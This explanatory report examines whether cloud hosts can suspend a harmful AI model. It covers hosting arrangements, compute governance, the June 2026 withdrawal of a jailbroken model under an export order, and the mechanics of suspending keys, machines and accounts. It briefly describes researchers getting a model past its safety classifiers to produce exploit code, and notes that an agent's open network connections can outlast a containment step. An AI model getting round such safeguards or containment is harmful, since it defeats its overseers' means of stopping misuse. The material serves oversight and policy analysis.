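# Can cloud providers shut down a harmful AI deployment?

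## What does a cloud provider control when it hosts an AI model?

A cloud provider rents out computing power, storage and software services from its data centres. The largest providers, chiefly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers. Smaller firms that specialise in renting out AI chips are called neoclouds. Most of the powerful AI models in use today run on machines owned by a handful of these companies. In principle, a provider can stop a model by withdrawing its computing power or by removing it from the catalogue through which customers order it. How much control the provider has depends on whether it runs the model itself or only rents out a machine, in which case it knows little about what the customer has put on it.

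### What it takes to run a model

Training an AI model produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough chips can run the model. Running it to get answers is called inference. With a language model, the user's text, called the prompt, typically travels over the internet to a data centre, a building that houses networked computers and supplies them with power and cooling. The weights are already loaded there into the memory of AI chips, which are processors that do enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel. The chips use the prompt and the weights to compute a likely next fragment of text, append it, and repeat until the answer is complete.

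Chips must repeat this arithmetic for every answer, so a model with millions of users needs many copies of its weights running on many chips, day and night. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) note in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that this use is visible because machines that serve a model to customers need constant internet traffic, while machines that train one mostly read data stored on site.

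An AI service stops working when it loses its computing power. On 3 September 2026, an outage at a computing centre in Memphis took down SpaceXAI's chatbot, Grok, for three hours and 37 minutes, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. SpaceXAI also apologised to its "compute partners", the other firms that use its machines, as Bell (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*. Users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had trouble at around the same time, but no company has linked the failures, and OpenAI blamed a routing error of its own. Grok is the clearest example of this dependence because nobody had changed the model, and service resumed when the data centre came back online.

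The data centres behind advanced models house tens of thousands of AI chips and cost so much upfront that AI companies often rent capacity instead of building their own, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed in 2026 to rent all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, and it also relies on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, ITPro reported.

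Up to four parties can take part in a single exchange with a model. Suppose a hospital uses a note-taking program that a software firm built on Claude, and the firm pays AWS to run Claude. Anthropic is the developer, AWS is the host, and the software firm is the customer. The doctor who dictates the note is the end user, and AWS has no dealings with her.

### Three ways to host a model

The simplest case is a provider hosting its own AI model. Google made Gemini, runs it in its own data centres and sells access through Google Cloud, so it can cut off a customer or withdraw the model without anyone else's agreement.

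Hyperscalers also sell access to other companies' models through model marketplaces: Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI (now part of its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform) and Microsoft Foundry. The customer sends prompts to an address at the marketplace and gets answers back. The customer never handles the weights and, according to Google Cloud, has no infrastructure to manage.

The company that runs a marketplace model varies, even for the same model. On Bedrock, it is AWS. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states that each developer's models sit in a dedicated deployment account inside AWS that the developer cannot enter. AWS handles the prompts and limits how much each customer may use. For most models, it keeps no record of what customers type. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, is an exception because Anthropic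 makes human review a condition of access. AWS may hold those prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and its staff may read them. AWS's *Data retention* states that they do not go to Anthropic, so Anthropic cannot see what Bedrock's customers do with the model.

Google runs one of its two versions of Claude in much the same way. It controls quotas, data handling and when a model is retired, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. Microsoft likewise processes the prompts for models that it hosts in Foundry and sells by usage, and does not pass those prompts to the developer, according to its *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*.

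The same marketplaces also sell access to models that the developer runs. AWS offers a second route to Claude, called Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic operates the service and processes prompts outside AWS's systems. AWS handles sign-in, access controls and billing, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. AWS warns customers that its compliance certifications and audit reports cover Bedrock but not Claude Platform on AWS. Google also offers a second version of Claude, which Anthropic manages.

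Microsoft Foundry differs from the other platforms because Anthropic operates Claude there in every case. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models are available on Azure's machines, but Fable 5.2 runs on Anthropic's infrastructure even when a customer orders it through Foundry. Microsoft can still refuse to serve that customer, but it can't stop Fable 5.2 by switching off its own machines.

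The last option is infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS), in which a customer rents physical computers, or virtual machines (portions of a computer that software makes behave like separate computers), and installs whatever it likes, including its own model. Anthropic does this with its own secret weights. Many others do it with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. OpenAI released two of these, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025 through the download site Hugging Face and Microsoft's marketplace. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that a government can run them on a classified network cut off from the internet, without having any relationship with OpenAI or negotiating a usage policy. Once a customer has installed an open-weight model on a rented machine, the host can shut it down but the developer can't, although the host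 can learn only a limited amount about what the machine is being used for.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who sees the prompts | Who can stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own product (Gemini on Google Cloud) | The provider | The provider, within its privacy terms | The provider |
| Marketplace model that the host runs (Claude on Bedrock, Google-managed Claude) | The developer, and the host in the copy it runs | The host; on Bedrock, AWS staff may read them only for certain models | The host directly; the developer has to go through the host |
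| Marketplace model that the developer runs (Claude Platform on AWS, Claude in Foundry) | The developer | The developer; the marketplace handles identity and billing | The developer for everyone; the marketplace for customers who buy through it |
| Customer's model on rented machines (a downloaded gpt-oss model) | The customer | The customer; ordinarily not the host | The customer; the host by stopping the machines or closing the account |

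Most of the information in this table comes from the companies' descriptions of their own systems. These descriptions are good evidence of who is formally responsible for what, but weaker evidence of what an engineer at the host could do in an emergency, because the owner of a machine can always unplug it.

### Four targets of a suspension

A suspension is a reversible withdrawal of service. Its effects depend heavily on whether the host suspends an end user, a customer account, one model for everybody, or a developer's whole account.

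Cutting off a single end user does the least damage to others, but it is hard for a host to do. In the hospital example, AWS has a contract with the software firm and receives a stream of requests from it. The firm can tell one doctor from another because it issues their logins. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* also makes customers responsible for what their end users put into the service. A host that wants to cut off one abuser will usually have to ask the customer to do it.

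If the customer does nothing, the host can suspend the customer's account. AWS reserves the right to withdraw a customer's access to a single model or to all of Bedrock if the customer breaks the applicable terms or does not answer its enquiries. Suspension cuts off all of the customer's end users, including those who did nothing wrong. Suspending the account is also the natural step when a customer runs a model on rented machines, because the host knows who is paying but may not know which model is running.

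Withdrawing a model for all customers makes sense when the model itself is dangerous. *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres* recounts that in June 2026 Anthropic, on a US government order, shut off Claude Fable 5 for all customers three days after its launch. A host acting alone can withdraw a model only from its own catalogue, while copies at other hosts and the developer's own service keep running. Hosts also differ in whether they control routine retirements. Google sets the end date for the Claude models it runs, whereas Claude in Foundry follows Anthropic's schedule.

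The bluntest measure a cloud provider can take is to close a developer's whole account, as it could with any other customer. This would stop every model the developer serves from the provider's machines, along with any training under way there. Thousands of businesses that have never dealt with the provider could lose a service they depend on. Even then, the model might keep running elsewhere. Anthropic uses several providers, so if one cut it off, Claude would have less capacity and some services would break, but it would still run on the others.

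### Why hosts are called a chokepoint

The case for treating cloud providers as a chokepoint, a narrow place through which a lot of traffic has to pass, starts from the physical nature of chips. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield list four features that make computing power easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. It is detectable, because large-scale AI work takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a chip that one person is using is unavailable to another, and its owner can take it back. It is quantifiable, because anyone with access can count chips and measure what they do. Its supply is also concentrated, with a small number of firms at several steps between the design of a chip and the data centre that houses it. A model's weights have almost none of these features. They can be copied without removing the original file, and no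 one can recall the copy.

Each large host typically serves several AI companies, so a government can reach many developers by dealing with a few hosts. A host can also identify its heaviest users by how much computing they buy. Heim and colleagues compare hosts to banks, which must check who their customers are and block illicit payments, and to airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and in some circumstances refuse them boarding. They add that far fewer companies can host frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) than can run a bank.

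The argument is strongest for models that need many chips. As hardware and algorithms improve, reaching a given level of ability takes less computing power, and some specialised systems never needed much. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield give the example of AlphaFold 2, a protein-folding model that took about a hundredth of the computation used for GPT-4. A harmful model of that size would hardly stand out among a host's other workloads, and its owner might not need a host. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield also warn that control over computing power can be used to infringe civil liberties or entrench people already in power.

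### The four roles

Proposals to use hosts as a checkpoint between AI companies and governments go back at least to 2023, when Janet Egan and Lennart Heim published *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, which proposed that hosts verify their customers' identities. In March 2024 Heim, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, published a broader scheme with Egan and six others. *Governing Through the Cloud* assigns four roles to hosts, which it calls compute providers.

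As a securer, the host protects the weights, the training data and customers' confidential information from theft and sabotage. As a record keeper, it stores high-level information about who used how much computing power, so that investigators can trace an incident to a person or company. As a verifier, it checks the customer's identity, what kind of work is running on the machines, or whether a deployed system has any licence the law requires. As an enforcer, it restricts or cuts off computing power. For example, it could refuse to deploy an unlicensed model or disable an AI system that is out of control, such as one that spreads from computer to computer.

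The roles build on one another. In Heim and colleagues' sequence, a host first identifies a violation, for instance through its checks as a verifier, and then takes an action fixed in advance, such as reporting the customer to a regulator or limiting its access. Hosts already do most of the securing and record keeping, because they need to protect and bill their clients. Enforcement is also technically easy. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates denying cloud access as deployable now, whereas many other proposed controls would need new chips. Denying cloud access doesn't affect machines that an organisation keeps on its own premises, however. It is harder to know when to act and under whose rules. Heim and colleagues expected a regulator to set those rules, but their model is conceptual and leaves much of the legal detail open.

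Later writers have kept the four roles and put them to other uses. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats them as infrastructure that could enforce a state's export controls or, equally well, apply the graduated penalties of a community that shares its computers.

*Governing Through the Cloud* defines a compute provider as a firm that gives customers flexible use of hardware. It excludes services that offer ready-made models, noting only that the four roles could still help there, which is an important limit in today's market. Its analysis is therefore mainly about rented machines, which the host can shut off but whose use it can't see well. On a marketplace like Bedrock, the host operates the model, handles each prompt and can turn away a single account without affecting the rest, so it has far more information and control in each of the four roles than the paper assumed.

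## How was a model withdrawn from all three large clouds in June 2026?

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its newest model, Claude Fable 5, from its own products and from the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three days after launching it. The US government had barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. Customers lost access on the evening of 12 June and began to get it back on 1 July. Several people and companies recorded the times of events, which makes this a rare chance to measure how quickly a widely used model can be removed from the large clouds when its developer agrees.

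### The launch and Amazon's report

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 had few restrictions on cybersecurity work, and only a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive security programme, could use it. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone else, and Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company set these to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got past them would probably reach only harmless material.

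All three large cloud providers sold Fable 5 from the first day. AWS offered it on Bedrock and on Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates (AWS, 2026). Gerstenhaber (2026) announced it for Google Cloud in *Claude Fable 5*. Microsoft put it in Foundry and in GitHub Copilot, its subsidiary's coding assistant.

Besides hosting Fable 5, Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was an early Glasswing partner. Within two days of the launch, its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to prompt the model past its safeguards. The jailbroken model identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

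Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstructed what happened next by interviewing more than half a dozen people on various sides. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding first. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials during a call arranged for another purpose, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' most advanced models.

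In other accounts, Amazon's approach to the government looks less accidental. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report, and at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. A Politico source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

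The officials who received the report already distrusted Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The administration and Anthropic had also quarrelled over who could use Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic then added about 50, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. They also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

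### From a phone call to a written order

Officials spent hours on the morning of Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 1 pm Eastern Time, the government phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details, a source at Anthropic told Axios. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls that Amazon had found a narrow gap in the safeguards. Bessent told him he was making a bad decision, Politico reported.

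The 90-minute deadline passed at 2:30 pm with both models still online. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a written directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick under export-control law. It required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, and Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. Several hours of phone calls had not persuaded Anthropic to withdraw the models, but it complied with the directive that evening while objecting publicly.

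### Why Americans lost access too

The order applied only to foreigners, but it led to the model being withdrawn for everyone. US officials treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even within the United States, and call this a "deemed export". The order therefore covered foreign residents of the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, so Anthropic could not have complied just by blocking internet addresses outside the country.

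Anthropic would have had to check each user's nationality, which a home address or payment card does not reveal. It had no reliable way to do this in real time, and no time to build one because the order took effect immediately. The marketplaces would have made checking even harder. On Bedrock, AWS knows which firm is paying, but an American firm may employ foreigners and sell to end users AWS does not deal with, so each such firm would have had to check its own staff and users. Anthropic could be sure of complying only by switching the model off for all customers.

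Two weeks later the government partly got round the problem by approving organisations instead of individuals. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to named entities, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list named over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Approving organisations works for a model with a few known users, but it would not have worked for Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to hundreds of millions of people, and Fable 5 stayed off.

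### How long the withdrawal took

Anthropic announced the suspension on its status page at 8:50 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, according to the copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). AWS posted its own notice at 9:26 pm Eastern Time (01:26 UTC on 13 June). Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) preserves the wording of the AWS notice.

The third record comes from the software developer Simon Willison, who wrote a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute through Anthropic's own programming interface. He published the results in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026). The model answered at 9:57 pm, but at 9:59 pm he got an error message advising him to use Claude Opus 4.8, an older model.

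| Eastern Time, 12 June | Event | Since the 1 pm call | Since the written order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes | – | – |
| 2:30 pm | The 90 minutes run out | 1 h 30 min | – |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the written order | 4 h 21 min | – |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension | 7 h 50 min | 3 h 29 min |
| 9:26 pm | AWS posts its notice | 8 h 26 min | 4 h 05 min |
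| 9:59 pm | Willison's access fails | 8 h 59 min | 4 h 38 min |

Anthropic missed the 90-minute deadline by about seven and a half hours. It probably spent most of that time contesting the demand, which it had received only by telephone until the written order came at 5:21 pm. In the 4 hours and 38 minutes that followed, Anthropic had to read the directive, decide that it could not comply selectively, write a public statement and contact its hosts, as well as do the technical work. No one has published when it told its engineers to act, so it is not known how long that work took. Willison's account lost access between one request and the next.

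His log is also a reason to be cautious about official notices. He could still use Fable 5 at 9:01 pm, after Anthropic's status page had announced the suspension, and his script kept getting answers for almost another hour. For Bedrock, there is only a notice from AWS that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access", which doesn't show whether the model stopped there before or after 9:26 pm. Axios reported that access was generally lost at about 10 pm, which fits Willison's measurement, although his script tested only one account on one service.

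One evening is fast for withdrawing a product with hundreds of millions of users. But it would be slow if an attacker were already using the model to break into a bank, because they would have had both the afternoon and the evening to do it.

### What the three hosts did

AWS revoked access to Claude Fable 5 for all users in all regions, while its other Claude models kept working. It did so at Anthropic's request, according to its notice and Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*. The directive had gone to Anthropic, which then instructed AWS. Removing a model against the developer's wishes would be much harder for a host, and the June withdrawal does not show that a host can do it.

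Amazon could have tried to restrict Fable 5 on Bedrock before Anthropic asked it to, but there is no public sign that it did. By 11 June it had its researchers' report, and Jassy took the matter seriously enough to discuss it with the Treasury Secretary. Anthropic resisted demands to take the model down throughout Friday afternoon. Amazon has not explained its thinking, but it may have believed that the flaw did not justify a shutdown, or that the decision belonged to Anthropic or the government.

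There is less public information about what Microsoft and Google did. In a note dated 12 June, added to its launch announcement, GitHub (2026) said that it had suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot following Anthropic's statement, and that other Claude models remained available. The note gives no time of day. Microsoft's launch post for Foundry has no such note. If Foundry's version of Fable 5 ran on Anthropic's own machines, as the later Fable 5.2 does, Anthropic could have cut off Foundry's customers without any action by Microsoft.

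Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record the arrival of Fable 5 on 9 June but not its removal. The next entry, on 15 June, is about a training feature for Gemini. The best evidence that the model left Google Cloud and Foundry therefore comes from Anthropic, which said on 12 June that it was removing access for all users and on 30 June that it would "re-enable access on AWS, Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry". These statements are enough to establish that all three clouds lost the model, but not to compare how quickly they did.

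Firms that had built Fable 5 into their own products learned of the withdrawal in a less orderly way. At GitLab, a platform for software developers, the model stayed on its AI assistant's menu, and everyone who chose it got an error. GitLab's *Duo* (2026) records that staff fixed the problem by removing the model from the service.

### Was the withdrawal justified?

The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and how Anthropic had responded to it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the government's version on X the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the government had then "reluctantly" imposed the controls. In passages quoted by New Kerala (2026), Sacks also wrote that Anthropic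 had promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" in need of regulation but was now dismissing a jailbreak of it as not serious.

Lutnick's letter gave the further reason that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to a Reuters story carried by the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

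Anthropic answered the charge of refusal through unnamed sources, one of whom told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that the company had received no details in the first call and had never refused to fix anything. This is consistent with Sacks's account if Anthropic was willing to repair the safeguards but declined to take the model offline in the meantime. It fairly clearly did decline, since the model was still running hours after the deadline.

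Administration officials believed that the jailbreak had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos, the more dangerous version. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much narrower jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. The company said that the vulnerabilities the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It also complained that the government had supplied only verbal evidence, and argued that recalling models on such grounds would halt new releases across the industry.

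Over the following two weeks, Anthropic tested its claim. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. Anthropic then tested eight models on the one case in which Fable 5 had demonstrated an attack. All eight could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

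These results count heavily against the order, because a foreign intelligence service that lost Fable 5 could have got the same help from Kimi. Anthropic produced the results itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but it named the models, three of which belong to competitors. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a network ask every day. The officials quoted in the press gave no comparable technical detail.

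The administration still had an argument for a pause. Fable 5 was a version of a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, and only safeguards kept the public from using its full abilities. Anthropic had also said that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. An official who hears on a Thursday night that a respected company has got through the safeguards cannot know how far the next person will get. Weaker models succeeded at the same task, which shows that this jailbreak unlocked little, but not how much the next one would unlock.

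That is a stronger reason to ask for time to investigate than to impose a worldwide ban within a day, on evidence that the developer had not been able to examine properly. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review of the decision and that the law did not require one.

### The return

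Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. Two days later the company's head of international business told reporters in Seoul that he was very confident the models would return "in the coming days", but Fable 5 stayed offline for almost two more weeks.

Anthropic used the time to train a new classifier against the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, but it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers thought this of the old safeguards too, the case for the original order looks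 even weaker.

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would reach the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. One of his conditions was that Anthropic proactively look for and address security risks, DW reported. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

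Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July, and the company promised to restore it on the clouds as quickly as possible. An engineer at Classmethod, a Japanese firm that resells Claude, got an answer from the model on Bedrock at 2:50 am Eastern Time that day, a little over 18 days after AWS posted its notice. But Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that one way of calling the model worked while two others returned errors, even though Bedrock listed the model as active in five regions, up from two before the suspension.

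GitHub announced the same day that Fable 5 was available again in Copilot, in a post reproduced by TraeAI (2026). Google Cloud recorded neither the removal nor the return in its release notes. The Fable line next appears there on 1 September, when Google added Fable 5.1.

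## How does a suspension work technically, and what else does it break?

A cloud provider can cut off anything from a single access key to a customer's whole account. Narrower actions spare other users, but each leaves something running that an abuser can use. Suspending the account stops almost everything, but can take far longer to undo than to carry out. In May 2026, Google Cloud suspended the hosting company Railway by mistake and lifted the suspension within 20 minutes, but Railway's services were down for about eight hours.

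AWS and Google publish instructions for many of these actions so that customers can deal with intruders in their own accounts. A host owns the systems behind the controls, so it can presumably do at least as much. Like a customer, it has to weigh the factors listed in *Containment*, part of AWS's guide to handling security incidents: the likely damage, the need to preserve evidence, the effect on service and how long the measure has to last.

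### Keys, quotas and model names

A program identifies itself to the host with an access key, a secret code tied to an account. Once someone deactivates the key, the program's next request fails. The rest of the account keeps running, including any machines the program has already started. AWS's *Manage IAM access keys securely* therefore tells customers who have deactivated a stolen key to look for unfamiliar machines and users, and to search the activity logs, which still show what was done with the key. The account holder can easily undo the step by reactivating the key or creating another, which is a weakness if the account holder is the abuser.

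Many programs on AWS use temporary credentials instead, which last between 15 minutes and 36 hours. If the host merely stopped issuing new ones, an abuser could keep access for up to a day and a half. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that AWS checks permissions at every request, so the credentials stop working once someone removes their permissions, although the change may take a few minutes. The host can do this to one session without affecting the others. Removing the permissions of a whole role, which many programs may share, cuts off everyone who uses it. Google Cloud's service accounts, which are identities for software, have the same drawback. Disabling one stops access immediately but interrupts every workload that depends on it, according to EconoTimes' *Railway Issues Guidance for Potentially Exposed Google Cloud Keys* (2026).

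A quota is a limit on use, such as the amount of text a customer may send to a model each minute. If the host sets the quota to zero, new requests are refused, but answers already under way will normally finish. Stored data and logs stay where they are, and the host can lift the block by restoring the old quota. Quotas work less well against customers who rent machines. The host checks their quota when they start a machine, so machines already running stay on.

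The host can also disable a model identifier, the name a program uses to request a particular model, either for one account or for everybody, as AWS did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Other models and everything else in the account keep working. Programs that request the disabled model get errors until their owners choose a replacement. Re-enabling the identifier should restore service, although some ways of calling the model may take longer to recover, as they did when Fable 5 returned to Bedrock.

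### Machines, networks and storage

None of these steps stops a model that a customer has installed on a rented machine. The host can stop the machine itself, which immediately ends the model's work and erases anything held only in memory, including recent prompts and an agent's unfinished task. Files on permanent disks survive for investigators, but temporary drives may lose their contents. To undo the shutdown, someone restarts the machine and reloads the weights. Customers can also automate the process on Google Cloud, which offers abuse logs that can trigger the shutdown of a single virtual machine. Some customers run software that automatically replaces failed machines, and it may start a new copy of the model unless someone turns that software off first.

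Blocking network traffic preserves more evidence. AWS's *Support Automation Workflow SAW Runbook Contain a Compromised EC2 Instance* describes a tool that isolates a machine but leaves it intact and running. The tool first saves the old network settings so that the customer can restore them later. A model on the isolated machine can keep computing, and an investigator can still examine the machine's memory, but the model can't exchange messages with anyone.

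That is true only if the block covers connections that are already open. According to AWS's *Remediating a potentially compromised Amazon EC2 instance*, changing a machine's firewall rules stops future traffic but does not end existing tracked connections. An agent already connected to someone else's computer could keep working there until the host added another network rule. This matters much more for a harmful agent than for an ordinary website.

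Freezing storage stops a customer from changing its files. It does little to a running model, because the weights are already in the chips' memory, though the model may fail later when it needs to save something. According to Microsoft's *Azure subscription states*, disabling an Azure subscription (the unit through which a customer pays for and manages its resources) stops virtual machines and makes storage read-only, but the customer can still retrieve or delete resources. An abuser could therefore destroy the evidence. However, the page is mostly about unpaid bills and cancellations, and Microsoft may apply stricter settings in abuse cases.

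### The whole account

Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines* describes several levels at which Google can suspend a customer. Suspending a project, which is a container for related machines, data and settings, stops every workload inside it. Suspending a person's Google Cloud account locks them out of all their cloud projects but not their Gmail. Suspending a billing account stops every resource attached to it, even across multiple projects. In some cases Google disables a person's entire Google account, including their email and photos, but resources with another active owner keep running.

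In November 2026, Google admitted that its anti-hijacking systems had wrongly disabled the Google account of a developer who was trying to use Antigravity, its coding tool. According to *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026), the company said that misusing Gemini or Antigravity disables only that service, and only after a warning.

Account suspensions preserve stored data for a limited time. Google marks a project for deletion after nine months of suspension and deletes it about 30 days later, though it deletes some storage much sooner. Microsoft permanently deletes a disabled Azure subscription after one to 90 days, depending on its type. A host investigating a serious case would have to copy the evidence or halt the scheduled deletion.

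A wrongly suspended customer may wait up to three weeks for Google to process an appeal, according to ErikaB (2026), one of Google's community managers, in *Navigating Google Cloud Project Suspensions and the Appeals Process*. She warned that a customer who submits a second appeal may lose its place in the queue. In April 2026 the owner of a study app wrote that about 1,200 paying users had been unable to log in and that Google had not replied to his appeal after nine days. Google suspected that someone had misused the project's keys, according to fernandoredondo (2026) in *Suspended Google Cloud Project*.

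Suspension can also prevent the customer from fixing the problem. Google asks customers to list in their appeal the steps they have taken, such as removing exposed keys. In *Urgent GCP project suspended for resource hijacking* (2026), another customer complained that Google had locked him out of the pages where he could find and delete the leaked key. If these customers described their cases correctly, Google could have started by disabling the stolen keys, without cutting off the customers' users, but it may have feared that the intruders had created other ways in.

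Even a successful appeal does not restore everything at once. SSLMate got emails saying that Google had reinstated its projects, but could not open its control panel for another seven hours, according to *Google Suspended SSLMate's Cloud Account Again*. Google never told the company why it had suspended the account.

### Google Cloud's suspension of Railway

Railway deploys and hosts its customers' code. More than three million users run around ten million services and databases on it, according to TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026). Railway was itself a Google customer and spent an eight-figure sum with the company each year, according to Sharwood's *Google Cloud suspended major customer Railway.com without cause, causing outage* (The Register, 2026).

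On 19 May 2026, Google's automated systems suspended Railway's production account. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), Railway's own account of the outage, gives the time of the suspension as 22:20 UTC. But its log contains alarms from 22:10 and a diagnosis at 22:19, so the suspension must have taken effect about ten minutes earlier. Railway's resources seemed to its staff to have been deleted, and they filed an urgent ticket at 22:22. Google restored access to the account at 22:29.

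The machines stayed off and the disks stayed inaccessible. The first disk came back at 23:09 and the last at 23:54, but the network did not return until about 01:30 on 20 May. Railway then had to restart its own systems and check its customers' services layer by layer. It considered the outage over at 06:14. Railway did not yet know whether Google was responsible for the network's slow return.

The suspension also took down services that did not run on Google's machines. Railway ran some customers' services on AWS and on its own computers, and those machines never stopped. But the directory that Railway's network used to find each service was on Google Cloud. The network's saved copies of the directory began to expire at 22:35, and after that visitors got errors from programs that were still running. At the worst point, nobody could reach any Railway customer's service in any region. Customers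 could not get their database backups either, because they needed Railway's control panel to reach them.

Restarting also caused problems. Railway had to hold back queued software updates so they would not all run at once and overwhelm it. Its systems sent GitHub so many repeated requests that GitHub began to limit them, which temporarily blocked some users from logging in.

Khanduri and De Arkland wrote that Google had "incorrectly" suspended the account in an automated action against many accounts, without contacting customers first. They took full responsibility for designing a network that one supplier could bring down. Their colleague Angelo Saraceno told The Register that the company was "livid" and that Google's support team had taken an hour to engage. This seems to conflict with the log, in which Google restored the account seven minutes after the ticket, unless he meant help with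 the disks and the network.

Google had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) appeared. TechRadar reported, without naming its source, that Google had seen a surge of abuse across many accounts, particularly cryptocurrency mining. It also reported that Google had warned the affected users they might be locked out, which contradicts Railway's account. Railway runs code for millions of strangers, so some of them could easily be miners, and Saraceno suspected that Railway had somehow triggered an enforcement rule. Nobody has confirmed this. If it is right, Google's response to a few miners cut off a huge number of people who had nothing to do with them.

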